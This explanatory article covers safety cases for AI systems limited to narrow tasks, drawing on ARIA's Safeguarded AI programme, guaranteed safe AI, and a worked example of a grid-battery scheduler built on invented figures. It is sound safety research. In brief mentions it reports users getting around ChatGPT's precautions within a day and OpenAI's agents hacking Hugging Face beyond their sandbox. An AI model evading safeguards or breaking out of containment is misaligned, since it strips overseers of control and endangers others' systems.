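# Safety cases for AI in narrow tasks where people can audit the list of hazards

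## Safety cases, hazards and specifications

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and since 2024 AI developers and governments have taken up the idea for AI systems. One kind of AI safety case applies to systems that do one narrow task. People write down the task's hazards and the limits on the system in a document that others can check, and the developer then shows that the system stays within those limits.

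### The basic terms

The safety case for a passenger lift, for example, is the file in which its maker argues, from calculations, test records and a maintenance plan, that people can safely ride it in an office building. A hazard is a state or event of the system that can lead to harm, such as the car starting to move while its doors are open. The hazard is distinct from the harm because it can occur when nobody is in the doorway.

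A specification is a written statement of what the system must and must not do. The hazard specification is the part that sets out which states and events count as hazards and how rare each must be. For the lift, one line might read "the car moves with its doors open less than once in ten million trips". Some hazard specifications are written in plain English and some in mathematical logic.

Verification means showing that the system satisfies its specification. For a lift, an engineer might hold the doors open, press every button and confirm that the motor stays off. Validation means showing that the specification itself meets people's needs. A fire officer might read the list of hazards and ask why it doesn't include the lift opening its doors onto a burning floor. A lift that passes every verification test can still injure someone if the list omits a hazard.

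Before any of this, engineers have to decide what the argument covers. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how safety engineers at the University of York do this. They draw a system boundary around the parts that the designer controls, leaving the environment outside. If the boundary is too small, nobody is responsible for some of the risks, and if it is too large, the engineers are responsible for things they cannot influence. They also state the conditions under which the argument holds, called the operational design domain, or operating domain for short. For example, the lift's maker argues that the lift is safe for passengers in an office building and makes no claim about the same lift on a ship.

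### From nuclear plants to AI laboratories

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain first formally introduced the safety case in 1965, for its nuclear industry. Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant following design rules, such as a regulator's prescribed thickness for the wall of a pressure vessel. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts critics' objection that it gave developers no reason to assess the safety of the whole system.

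The safety case moved the burden of proof onto the developer. A system counts as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The argument must also be about outcomes, so a developer who cites good practice ("we used the best available tests") must explain why those tests imply acceptable risk. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Usually the developer writes the document, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator bases its decision on it.

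Safety cases have spread to defence, aerospace, healthcare, high-rise buildings and autonomous vehicles. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but that there is little empirical evidence on the question. They also report critics' objection that safety cases give false assurance, because a sound one is very hard to write or review. Safety engineers call this failure "paper safety", meaning a document written at the end to justify a decision already made.

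Safety cases reached frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. Buhl and colleagues sketched what an early one might contain. Their hypothetical system is a network with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, and the evidence is a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. This is called an inability argument, and it stops holding once the model acquires the ability.

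Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think the AI literature uses the term "safety case" but omits much of the method. In their field, a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly begin when a finished model awaits release, and they rest on the developer's failure to find a problem. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering choices at every stage of its development, and that the birdstrike test near the end is one step among many.

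In mid-September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company now prepares explicit safety cases before certain reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and reward) that it expects to raise a model's capabilities significantly, as Business Today reported in *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for such documents. Several senior managers should review the safety case and each should be able to veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The safeguards include cleaner training data, stronger containment, live monitoring and tamper-proof records of what the agents did. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models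 safer*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before outside release.

In the September guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It conceded that the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" would make it hard to match the rigor of safety cases for aviation or nuclear power.

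### Why a general-purpose assistant is hard to cover

A safety case needs a scope, and a general-purpose assistant's scope covers nearly everything people do with language and computers. Users may ask for a recipe, a legal letter, or help with a chemistry problem whose purpose is unclear. Nobody can list all these uses in advance, so nobody can check what might go wrong in each.

The harms are also hard to list. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do next, so a precise version of the rule would need a very detailed model of the world. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. The word "harm" is also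 vague, and people disagree in borderline cases about whether someone has been harmed.

Testing does not find every failure. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day. Ordinary safety engineering is poorly prepared for deliberate misuse because, as Long notes, it usually deals with harm from intended use, whereas some people will try to make a public chatbot misbehave.

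Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, concludes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects that safety cases for such models would rest on unprincipled judgement and serve mainly as a stamp of approval. Long is also doubtful, arguing that applying the engineering method to a highly capable system immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. Feakins and colleagues argue instead that established methods of hazard analysis still have much to offer, and they work through a case on deceptive models and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The dispute is about whether engineers can identify the hazards of a system whose abilities they discover only after building it. That question is much easier to answer for a system restricted to one task.

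### Checking a shorter document

Suppose an AI system only sets the charging current of a battery pack. Charging can go wrong in a few ways that engineers know well: a cell overheats, its voltage climbs too high, or the current exceeds what the cable can carry. An engineer can list each hazard with a numerical limit, and another engineer who has never seen the AI system can check whether the list is missing anything.

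The central idea of the approach is that if a task is narrow and people can write down its hazards, nobody has to understand the inside of the AI system. People instead check the hazard specification, its assumptions, and the evidence that the system satisfies the specification. This can greatly reduce what people must understand, since many people can read a list of temperature limits but not a trillion parameters. The safety case may still be long, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that those in established industries sometimes are.

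Narrowing the task also addresses part of their complaint about late justification, because restricting a system to battery charging is a design decision that the developer makes before training begins.

Precise specifications are already routine in some fields. Dalrymple and colleagues mention collision avoidance in robotics, controllers that keep a drone within a safe region, and software for medical devices. They also give examples for newer AI systems: a self-driving car could have rules about lawful driving and physical contact, a program that writes software could be required to produce code without security holes, and an automated drug-discovery system could have a cap on how dangerous its molecules may be. Each of these is easier to state than "do no harm", but the cap on molecules still depends on being able to predict toxicity.

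### World model, safety specification and verifier

The most formal version of the idea is guaranteed safe AI, a framework proposed by David Dalrymple and colleagues. Dalrymple was then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds a programme along these lines called Safeguarded AI. The framework has three components.

The world model, also called the environment model, is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. Engineers need it to check rules about outcomes as well as outputs. For example, they can check from the software alone that an insulin pump never commands more than five units in an hour. To check that the patient's blood sugar never falls to a dangerous level, they also need a model of how the body responds to insulin. The world model only needs enough detail to express the hazards in question, and it should err on the side of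 predicting too much danger.

The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues place the options on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 0 there is no specification, and at level 1 a group of people judge safety by their intuitions. At level 3, people write formal rules by hand for a few limited properties, as in the battery charger example. At level 5, an AI system drafts the specification in parts and people audit every part. At level 7, the specification would capture everything that humans might want in every context. A safety case for a narrow task doesn't need level 7. Under the framework, the tolerable level of risk should also reflect society's view, ideally after collective deliberation, so engineers should not be the only ones who choose the number for each hazard.

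The verifier produces the guarantee that connects the AI system to the other two components. For a given system, world model and specification, the guarantee typically has the form

P(the system violates the specification, according to the world model) ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest probability of violation that people have agreed to accept. In the strongest case the verifier supplies a formal proof that no violation can occur in the model at all. Such a proof can serve as a certificate: it may be very hard to find, but a simple program can check it once it exists. Where no proof is within reach, the verifier may supply a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate of that bound which improves as the computer runs for longer.

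This scheme does not depend on how the developer produced the AI system or on whether anyone can interpret it, but its guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a proof covers n steps of operation and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system will satisfy its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, if the probability of error is at most 1 in 10,000 per step, a perfect proof over 1,000 steps gives a real-world assurance of about 90%.

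A second condition is that the world model must include every effect of the AI system that matters to the specification. A proof about charging currents can't be relied on if the charger's software can also open a network connection. Wiring can limit what a simple controller affects, but containing a highly capable model is a serious problem, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that developers should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off computing environment) alone to contain such models.

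### Less formal versions

Ordinary safety engineering follows the same plan with less mathematics. The hazard specification may be a table in plain English, the environment model may be a set of stated assumptions about roads or patients, and the evidence may come from tests. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, and one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. "Probably" is somewhat too strong, because a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles would still complete such a test without a failure about 37% of the time. The conclusion also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to cautious autonomous vehicles.

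Fault trees, which engineers have used for decades, show how failures of individual parts combine into a failure of the whole system. If a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle at most once in 1,000 encounters, and if their misses are independent, both miss it at most once in a million. Most of the doubt is then about whether the misses are independent. An auditor can question that without knowing how either detector works, for instance by pointing out that heavy snow might blind both at once.

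## The structure of the argument, with a worked example

A safety case for a narrow task can have a structure similar to a fault tree, which traces how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole system. One top claim depends on a few supporting claims, and reviewers ask how each supporting claim might be false.

### An invented example: a grid battery

Suppose a utility owns a battery the size of a few shipping containers, next to a substation. Every five minutes, an AI scheduler reads electricity prices, a demand forecast and the cell temperatures, then sets how fast the battery charges or discharges. The example and all its numbers are invented.

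The utility wants at most 1 hazardous event, such as an overheated cell, in 1,000 years of operation, or a probability of about 0.001 per year. The target applies only to events that scheduling can cause. A factory defect that makes an idle cell overheat belongs in the manufacturer's safety case.

Testing alone can hardly establish such a rate. To show it with 95% confidence, the utility would need about 3,000 battery-years without an event, for example by running 1,000 identical batteries for three years. It therefore has to build the case from smaller claims that people can check sooner.

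### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many AI safety cases use a notation with three elements, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the scheduler never heats a cell above its limit". Evidence, such as a year of temperature readings, establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence justifies the claim. Engineers split a large claim into smaller ones until each has evidence that directly supports it.

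An argument often holds only under some condition. For example, the temperature readings support the claim only if the sensors sit at the hottest points in the battery. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, which concerns their method for building and judging safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call such a condition a side claim. They give it its own place in the diagram because most of the remaining doubt is often about side claims.

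Writing every safety case from scratch is slow, and many AI developers have never written one. Lee and colleagues, mostly at CSIRO (Australia's national science agency), therefore propose templates, which are partly written arguments with blanks for the system, its limits and the evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) had already offered templates for machines such as self-driving vehicles.

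Several of the newer templates suit narrow tasks. One claim is that the system is safe under the conditions it was validated for, and that it halts or hands over to a person outside them. Another is that the system lacks some ability. Lee and colleagues separate inabilities that come from outside controls ("the scheduler has no internet connection") from those that depend on the model's own behaviour ("the model refuses such requests"). An auditor can check the outside controls by inspecting the wiring and software permissions.

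The templates also address weaknesses that Lee and colleagues found in 112 studies of safety cases. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without stating whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe. Many did not state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release. Each template therefore has fields for the threshold, the quality of the evidence and the changes that reopen the case. For the battery, the threshold would be 1 event in 1,000 years, and the changes might include a software update or a new type of cell.

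### The four supporting claims

The top claim for the battery is that scheduling causes a hazardous event with a probability of at most 0.001 per year. Four supporting claims are enough to establish it:

- The domain claim is that the system stays in its operating domain, or that a safeguard makes it safe as soon as it leaves.
- The coverage claim is that the hazard specification includes every hazard the system can cause in that domain, with limits strict enough to prevent it.
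- The model claim is that the environment model allows for everything the surroundings can really do.
- The compliance claim is that the system meets the specification in every situation the model allows.

Suppose all four claims hold for a whole year. The battery stays in its domain, and nothing happens around it that the model rules out. The scheduler therefore keeps every quantity in the specification within its limit. Since the specification includes every hazard, no hazardous event occurs. So if one does occur, at least one of the claims has failed.

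*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, includes most of these pieces in a broader scheme of linked modules. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. An ethics module addresses whether benefits and risks are shared fairly among the people affected, who for a battery would include the neighbours. Below it, a system module covers the whole machine and the people who work with it, and a model module covers the AI component. The model module has one version for AI trained for a specific purpose and another for general-purpose models.

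The system module requires the machine to be sufficiently safe both inside and outside its defined operating context, so the domain claim includes a safeguard. For example, a heatwave will eventually exceed the battery's stated temperature range, and disconnecting the battery promptly is an acceptable response.

Habli and colleagues attach a separate argument to the list of hazardous scenarios, explaining how people generated, reviewed and updated the list. They say confidence that the list is complete is fundamental, since the rest of the system module covers the listed hazards one at a time.

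One of their medical examples shows what listing a hazard can achieve. An AI system learned by reinforcement learning to recommend doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure, so the engineers counted how often the system recommended one. It did so in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The engineers added a penalty for large changes, gave the system information about the previous dose and retrained it. The rate fell to 8%, still above the clinicians' rate. The engineers would have had no reason to count sudden dose changes or add the penalty if nobody had listed such changes as a hazard.

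For an AI component with a specific purpose, the main claim in the BIG argument is that it satisfies its safety requirements "in the defined environment". The four-claim structure splits this claim in two, because a component can pass every test in the defined environment while the real one differs. Habli and colleagues describe such a difference in intensive care. Under hospital procedure, a nurse should have a written prescription before giving a drug by infusion. In emergencies, nurses sometimes start the infusion on a doctor's spoken instruction and receive the prescription later. An AI tool designed around the written procedure could meet its specification and still delay an urgent drug, which would be a failure of the model claim in the four-claim structure.

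### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason a claim in a safety case may fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case includes the claim that it can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is "unless there is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up".

Defeaters come in two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a log showing that the scheduler overheated a cell. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim without showing it to be false. For example, if the utility learns that its temperature sensors read three degrees low, the readings no longer prove that the cells stayed within their limits all year, although the cells may have done so.

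The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares defeaters in a safety case to hazards in a machine, because engineers have to search for both. The search also counters confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only the evidence that favours one's own view. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend giving part of the search to outsiders whose explicit task is to find flaws. Under the rules they apply, a claim with an open defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top-level claim.

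The search for defeaters is still haphazard. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar (2025) sorted real examples into seven broad categories because engineers had no common structure for finding them. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar and colleagues drew on 46 papers to list 16 things that a record of a defeater should contain, including who raised it and with what expertise, which component it affects, what risk remains after the fix, and what would reopen the question. They also want engineers to keep rejected challenges on file so that a later auditor can see why the team rejected them. They have tried the cards on two systems but have not yet run user studies, so it is unknown whether the cards help reviewers find more problems.

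Some defeaters remain after all reasonable work. A team may accept one as a residual doubt if it can justify treating the risk as small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby add that small doubts can accumulate, so a team might accept ten minor warnings from a program that checks code, but not a hundred.

### Adding up the risk

For the battery, suppose the utility's engineers give each claim a probability of failing in any one year.

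| Claim | How it might fail | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | A technician fits cells of a different chemistry and the scheduler keeps running | 0.0002 |
| Coverage | The specification limits cell temperature but omits flammable gas collecting in the container, and gas collects | 0.0005 |
| Model | A clogged filter lets the cells heat faster than the model allows | 0.0002 |
| Compliance | A rare combination of inputs leads the scheduler to break a listed limit | 0.0001 |

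Since every hazardous event requires at least one of these failures,

P(hazardous event in a year) ≤ 0.0002 + 0.0005 + 0.0002 + 0.0001 = 0.001,

which just meets the target.

This addition does not assume that the failures are independent. A heatwave might take the battery out of its domain and also make the cooling model wrong. The sum then counts the same bad day twice, so it overestimates the risk, which is safer than underestimating it. The probability of at least one failure would be 0.0005 if the failures overlapped as much as possible, and 0.0009997, almost the same as the sum, if they were independent.

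Bloomfield and Rushby call this method the sum of doubts and confirm that it needs no assumption about how the claims depend on one another. They no longer recommend it for general use, because it gives very low confidence in the top claim of a large argument with substantial doubts, whatever the argument's shape. In their example, reviewers hold three claims with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence, and the sum of doubts gives the parent claim at least 55%. But if the three are independent lines of support for the same conclusion, the right answer is 99.7%. The battery's top claim needs all four of the claims below it, so they are not alternative lines of support. Their doubts are also so small that adding them loses almost no accuracy.

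A high confidence target for the whole case requires even higher confidence in each part. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks that depended on seven separate judgements all holding. For 95% confidence in the fragment, each judgement needed about 99.3%, and they doubted that anyone could justify such figures for claims about future attacks. The battery's four claims would each need 99.975% if they shared the risk equally. The model claim has a yearly allowance of 0.0002. Spread over the scheduler's roughly 105,000 decisions a year, this allows about two chances in a billion per decision that the model is wrong in a way that matters.

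The utility can also use the sum to decide where further effort would help. Suppose it pays for a better proof of compliance, which cuts the probability of a violation from 0.0001 to 0.000001. The total falls to 0.000901, a reduction of about 10%. Even a perfect proof would leave 0.0009. If the utility instead halves the missing-hazard figure, from 0.0005 to 0.00025, the total falls to 0.00075, a reduction of 25%.

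These percentages depend on the invented numbers. If violations were the largest term, improving the proof would be the better choice. But the same limit applies whenever engineers divide an argument by hazard. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, one part of the case deals with hazard 1, another with hazard 2, and a third with everything else, including both hazards at once. A side claim is that these parts are complete and do not overlap. The reviewers' confidence in the parts averages 90.5%, weighted by risk, and their confidence in the side claim is 99%, which gives 89.6% overall. Perfect evidence on every part would raise overall confidence only to 99%.

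### A figure that nobody can measure

The missing-hazard figure is the largest in the sum. It is also the hardest to justify, because engineers cannot test for hazards that nobody has thought of. They can estimate the domain figure from tests of the safeguard, the model figure by comparing predictions with site records, and the compliance figure from a proof or a large set of simulations.

Barrett and colleagues met the same difficulty in their cyberattack case. Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of the likelihood and severity of each residual doubt, but when the doubt concerns an unknown kind of attack, the assessor has no basis for estimating either. The safety case they studied relied on monitoring to catch new attacks after release. They pointed out that this only moves the doubt to the monitor, since nobody can be sure it will detect something new.

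Other critics object to such numbers in general. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in safety cases and argue that the results convey false precision. Bloomfield and Rushby favour using numbers but concede that doing so can be dangerous. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, engineers worried about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low. Words can also mislead. Planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion were told that it had a "fair chance" and understood the phrase differently from one another.

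Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confidence figures are subjective judgements and say the figures are mainly useful for comparisons. In an example about software testing, they admit that they made up every probability. The calculation still showed that much of the weakness lay in the reference used to decide whether a test result was correct. When they added a check on the quality of the specification, the chance that faulty software would pass fell from 33% to 13%. The utility should likewise vary the missing-hazard figure for the battery and see whether its decision changes. At 0.0003 the battery easily meets its target, but at 0.002 it fails however good the proof is.

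Reviewers can also break the judgement into parts that are easier to discuss. Bloomfield (2024) gives a formula for this in a set of conference slides:

expected failure probability = target × confidence + worst case × (1 − confidence).

Suppose the battery's reviewers are 98% confident that omitted hazards cause events with a probability of at most 0.0001 per year, and believe that the probability is at most 0.02 per year if they are wrong. The overall annual probability is then at most 0.0001 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 0.0005. Four-fifths of this comes from the 2% chance that the reviewers are wrong. To halve it, they would have to raise their confidence to about 99.2%, which would be hard to justify because people who audit such lists do miss hazards.

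The worst case may be easier to improve. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience when the hazards are unknown. For the battery, this could mean an independent switch that disconnects it when temperature, pressure or gas readings look abnormal, whatever the cause. If the switch halved the worst case to 0.01, the missing-hazard figure would fall to about 0.0003, even if nobody had found a missing hazard.

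Some engineers count defeaters instead of assigning a probability. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one such score, the Baconian probability, in which 8|10 means that the team has resolved eight of the ten defeaters it identified. The score is easy to check, but it does not define how much confidence should rise with each resolved defeater, and it leaves out any hazard that nobody raised. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check that the logic is sound and then try to defeat the argument. The number comes last, and a good one cannot make up for failing either test.

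Operating experience can also correct the judgement. Suppose the utility runs 100 batteries under the same specification for a year and sees no event from an omitted hazard. If the true probability were the worst case of 0.02 per battery, the chance of this would be only about 14%. By Bayes' rule, the reviewers' doubt should then fall from 2% to about 0.3%, and the missing-hazard figure from 0.0005 to about 0.00016.

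This calculation treats the worst case as the only alternative, but a rarer hazard could easily go undetected for a year. A hazard that appears only in old cells would also go undetected, however many new batteries the utility ran. Batteries that share a specification also share its omissions. If the reviewers are wrong and the worst case is true, a fleet of 1,000 such batteries would have about 20 hazardous events a year, rather than the one expected from their safety cases.

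## Which tasks are narrow enough

The grid battery in the invented example is a convenient case because engineers understand its chemistry, the list of its hazards fits on a page, and the scheduler controls only one quantity. Many of the tasks people want to give AI are harder to define. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had to decide which of them to try first in Safeguarded AI, its £59 million programme to build what it called a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper is an AI system that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and lets that AI operate only within an agreed specification.

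*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding document, lists seven criteria for a suitable task. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted a demonstration within a few years, so a task that failed the criteria then might pass them later.

### Seven criteria, tested on the electricity grid

Balancing a grid means matching electricity supply to demand at every moment. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal level, 50 hertz in Britain. A large fall can cause blackouts. Dalrymple named grid balancing as a possible early demonstration.

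One criterion is that the task is "known in principle". Scientists should broadly agree on how the system works, and people should be able to measure it in enough detail. The difficulty should come from how many parts the system has or, less preferably, from how much computing the task needs. Grid balancing meets this criterion because engineers can write down the equations for the current and voltage in every line. Their knowledge of the network still has gaps because households keep installing solar panels, and Dalrymple lists keeping network models up to date as a separate application.

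The task should also be "predictable in principle", meaning that small errors in the starting measurements do not grow large enough to make the forecast useless. An error that doubles every day grows about a thousandfold in ten days. Grid balancing meets this condition over minutes and hours because variations in demand average out across millions of households. Wind and solar output is harder to predict, so the operator keeps reserves to cover forecasting errors.

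Dalrymple's scalability criterion requires the same problem to come in several sizes, from almost trivial to so large that solving it would be a "game-changer". For the grid, the sizes might be one battery, a street, a town, a region and the whole country. Engineers can check a new method on the small versions, where they can find the right answer another way. *ARIA SAGEflex*, by the power systems group PSAL Oxford, describes the largest version, in which Britain needs to connect millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade, too many for a central computer to direct one by one.

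Another criterion is a need for high trust, by which Dalrymple means that firms hold back from automating the task because AI is too unreliable. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn to work together, could coordinate the grid's many devices, but PSAL Oxford says grid operators have not adopted it because it has no safety guarantees. This is the researchers' account of the operators' reasons, given in a description of their own project.

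There should also be an existing baseline, some costly or approximate way of doing the task with which engineers can compare the new system numerically. Grid operators already balance supply and demand every day. The baseline can matter for the specification too. Dalrymple gives an example of a safety requirement that, in words, has the form

P(the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 1 in 10,000.

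If "doing nothing" meant leaving the grid unbalanced, it would cause a blackout. The AI could then harm anyone the blackout would have harmed, without those harms counting towards the limit. A grid operator would do better to compare the AI with the existing controller, after checking that the controller is safe.

The last two criteria are large-scale relevance and the absence of bias. The relevance criterion in the 2024 thesis was benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. For the grid, PSAL Oxford cites an International Energy Agency estimate that flexible devices could save $270 billion in network costs worldwide by 2040. Bias is a small concern for readings of voltage and current, but a large one for a model of crime. Dalrymple warns that even a fully transparent model can have hard-to-notice bias in its parameters and structure.

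None of the seven criteria directly concerns whether people can list the hazards. A task can be well understood and predictable while people still disagree about what counts as harm. A safety case that people can audit therefore also requires that people can name the hazards and agree on a limit for each. Grid balancing meets this condition too, because engineers already work with a permitted range of frequencies and a maximum load for each line.

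### Advice to people

An assistant that answers any question about health, money, law or family life easily meets the criteria about value. People need to trust advice about a lump or a mortgage, and the market would be large.

A general-purpose assistant that gives advice fails the criteria about knowledge and prediction. There is no agreed theory of how a paragraph of advice changes what a particular person does next, and the assistant knows little about that person beyond what they have typed. Averaging makes the demand of a million homes predictable, but it does not help with one reader. The baseline is also unclear, since the alternative might be a doctor, a friend, a search engine or no advice at all. To apply Dalrymple's requirement, engineers would have to know what the same person would have done without the assistant. The list of hazards would be endless, as it is for any general-purpose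 assistant. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI have conceded that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots.

Some kinds of advice become narrow enough once the developer restricts the output. For example, a developer might limit a program to choosing a pupil's next exercise from a fixed set, based on test results. ARIA's call for application projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), listed personalised curriculum design as a possible area, along with medical devices and patient triage.

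A developer can also narrow the claim in the safety case. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* does this for road traffic, where other people are also hard to predict, by covering only crashes the car causes. It uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for how a car must drive to avoid causing a crash. Engineers first measure how often the sensors fail. They then put simple, proven code between the neural network and the controls to block any action that breaks the rules. If the sensors are right and everyone else obeys the law, the car will not cause a crash, so the chance that it causes one depends on how often the sensors are wrong.

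The drawback is a weaker guarantee. It does not cover a pedestrian who steps out away from a crossing or a driver who runs a red light, and a city might reasonably want protection in those cases too. The essay also adds proof to what it describes as a "largely solved problem". Its argument is that the method can handle a messy setting, and it gives little reason to think the method lets AI do work that it could not do otherwise.

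The same essay suggests a similar rule for dangerous advice. The law already forbids people to give material help to a bioterrorist, and developers could hold an AI system to the same standard, with a strong bias towards refusing when in doubt. The essay admits that a formal version would be hard to write. Even a good one would cover only one of the many hazards of open-ended advice.

### ARIA's programme and its change of course

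ARIA wanted to finish its programme with a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain. The AI system would have to beat existing operations on performance and robustness, in a setting where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

Dalrymple divided the work into three parts, each meant to refute a sceptical claim. The tooling teams would build a language for models, specifications and proofs, to refute the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The machine-learning team would train a controller with proven safety bounds, to refute the claim that such a controller could not compete. The application teams would get an organisation to use the result, to refute the claim that the economy would adopt only mainstream AI.

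ARIA started work on applications early to learn what users needed. In its August 2024 call, it offered £5.4 million to about ten pilot teams, which would study customers' needs, find data and write models and specifications by hand. Two to four teams would then share about £8 million to build a proof of concept and a deployable product. ARIA's stretch goal was for an operator to be using such a system in practice by 2028. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported nine pilot teams, two of them led from Oxford.

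In November 2025 ARIA dropped the programme's machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon appear in general-purpose models anyway, so a dedicated team was worth much less. He had already told colleagues he would probably select none of the applicants.

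ARIA next cancelled the second phase of the applications, the follow-on funding for physical systems, but let the pilots run to their planned end. It explains on the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the demonstrations were meant to show a way of deploying AI with much less risk than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA had based this strategy on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and it concluded that the pace of progress had proved the assumption false.

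Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she moved the £18 million to tooling. She also judged that timely international consensus on the gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The plan changed from persuading the world to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers to making the systems that society depends on harder to break.

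The new thesis starts with cybersecurity, although ARIA left verified software out of its August 2024 call because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. Software is a much easier case under Dalrymple's criteria because a program's code largely determines what it does, so engineers need no separate model of weather, patients or traffic. Dalrymple's other reasons for the change were that results come faster in information technology and that tools for checking software could also help people oversee AI systems that carry out research.

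His leading idea for a first product was a formally verified firewall to secure the connections used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems used to send signals over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, where attackers can reach them. Securing a grid's connections is a much smaller task than balancing its supply and demand, and the hazards are easier to state.

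Ammann still wants to move on to physical systems, including energy, transport and medical devices, as the tools improve, but leaves open whether ARIA will hold another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year. She puts weather and epidemic modelling in a separate category, where the goal is a model that people can audit rather than certified autonomous control. Dalrymple had listed both alongside grid control in 2024, although weather forecasting is the standard example of a task in which small errors grow.

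### What the pilots delivered

One pilot, SAILS, worked on medicine supply chains. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built a library and mathematical models of the main processes, and identified the most promising uses. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

The Oxford grid project, SAGEflex, set out to produce test problems of increasing size and a software platform for training and comparing controllers. PSAL Oxford lists two main outputs from 2026: a method for coordinating large numbers of household devices within the limits of the network, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by capping the power of their processors from moment to moment. The group does not claim a quantitative safety guarantee for either.

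This is roughly what ARIA had asked of the pilots, whose job was to establish requirements and test problems. ARIA cancelled the phase that was meant to produce the proof of concept and the product, so the programme never tested whether a gatekeeper could run part of a real grid or supply chain better than existing methods. ARIA gave other reasons for changing course, so the decision is only weak evidence that such systems are infeasible. But two years of work by a well-funded sponsor have not produced the demonstration sceptics were asking for.

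### How much useful work the approach covers

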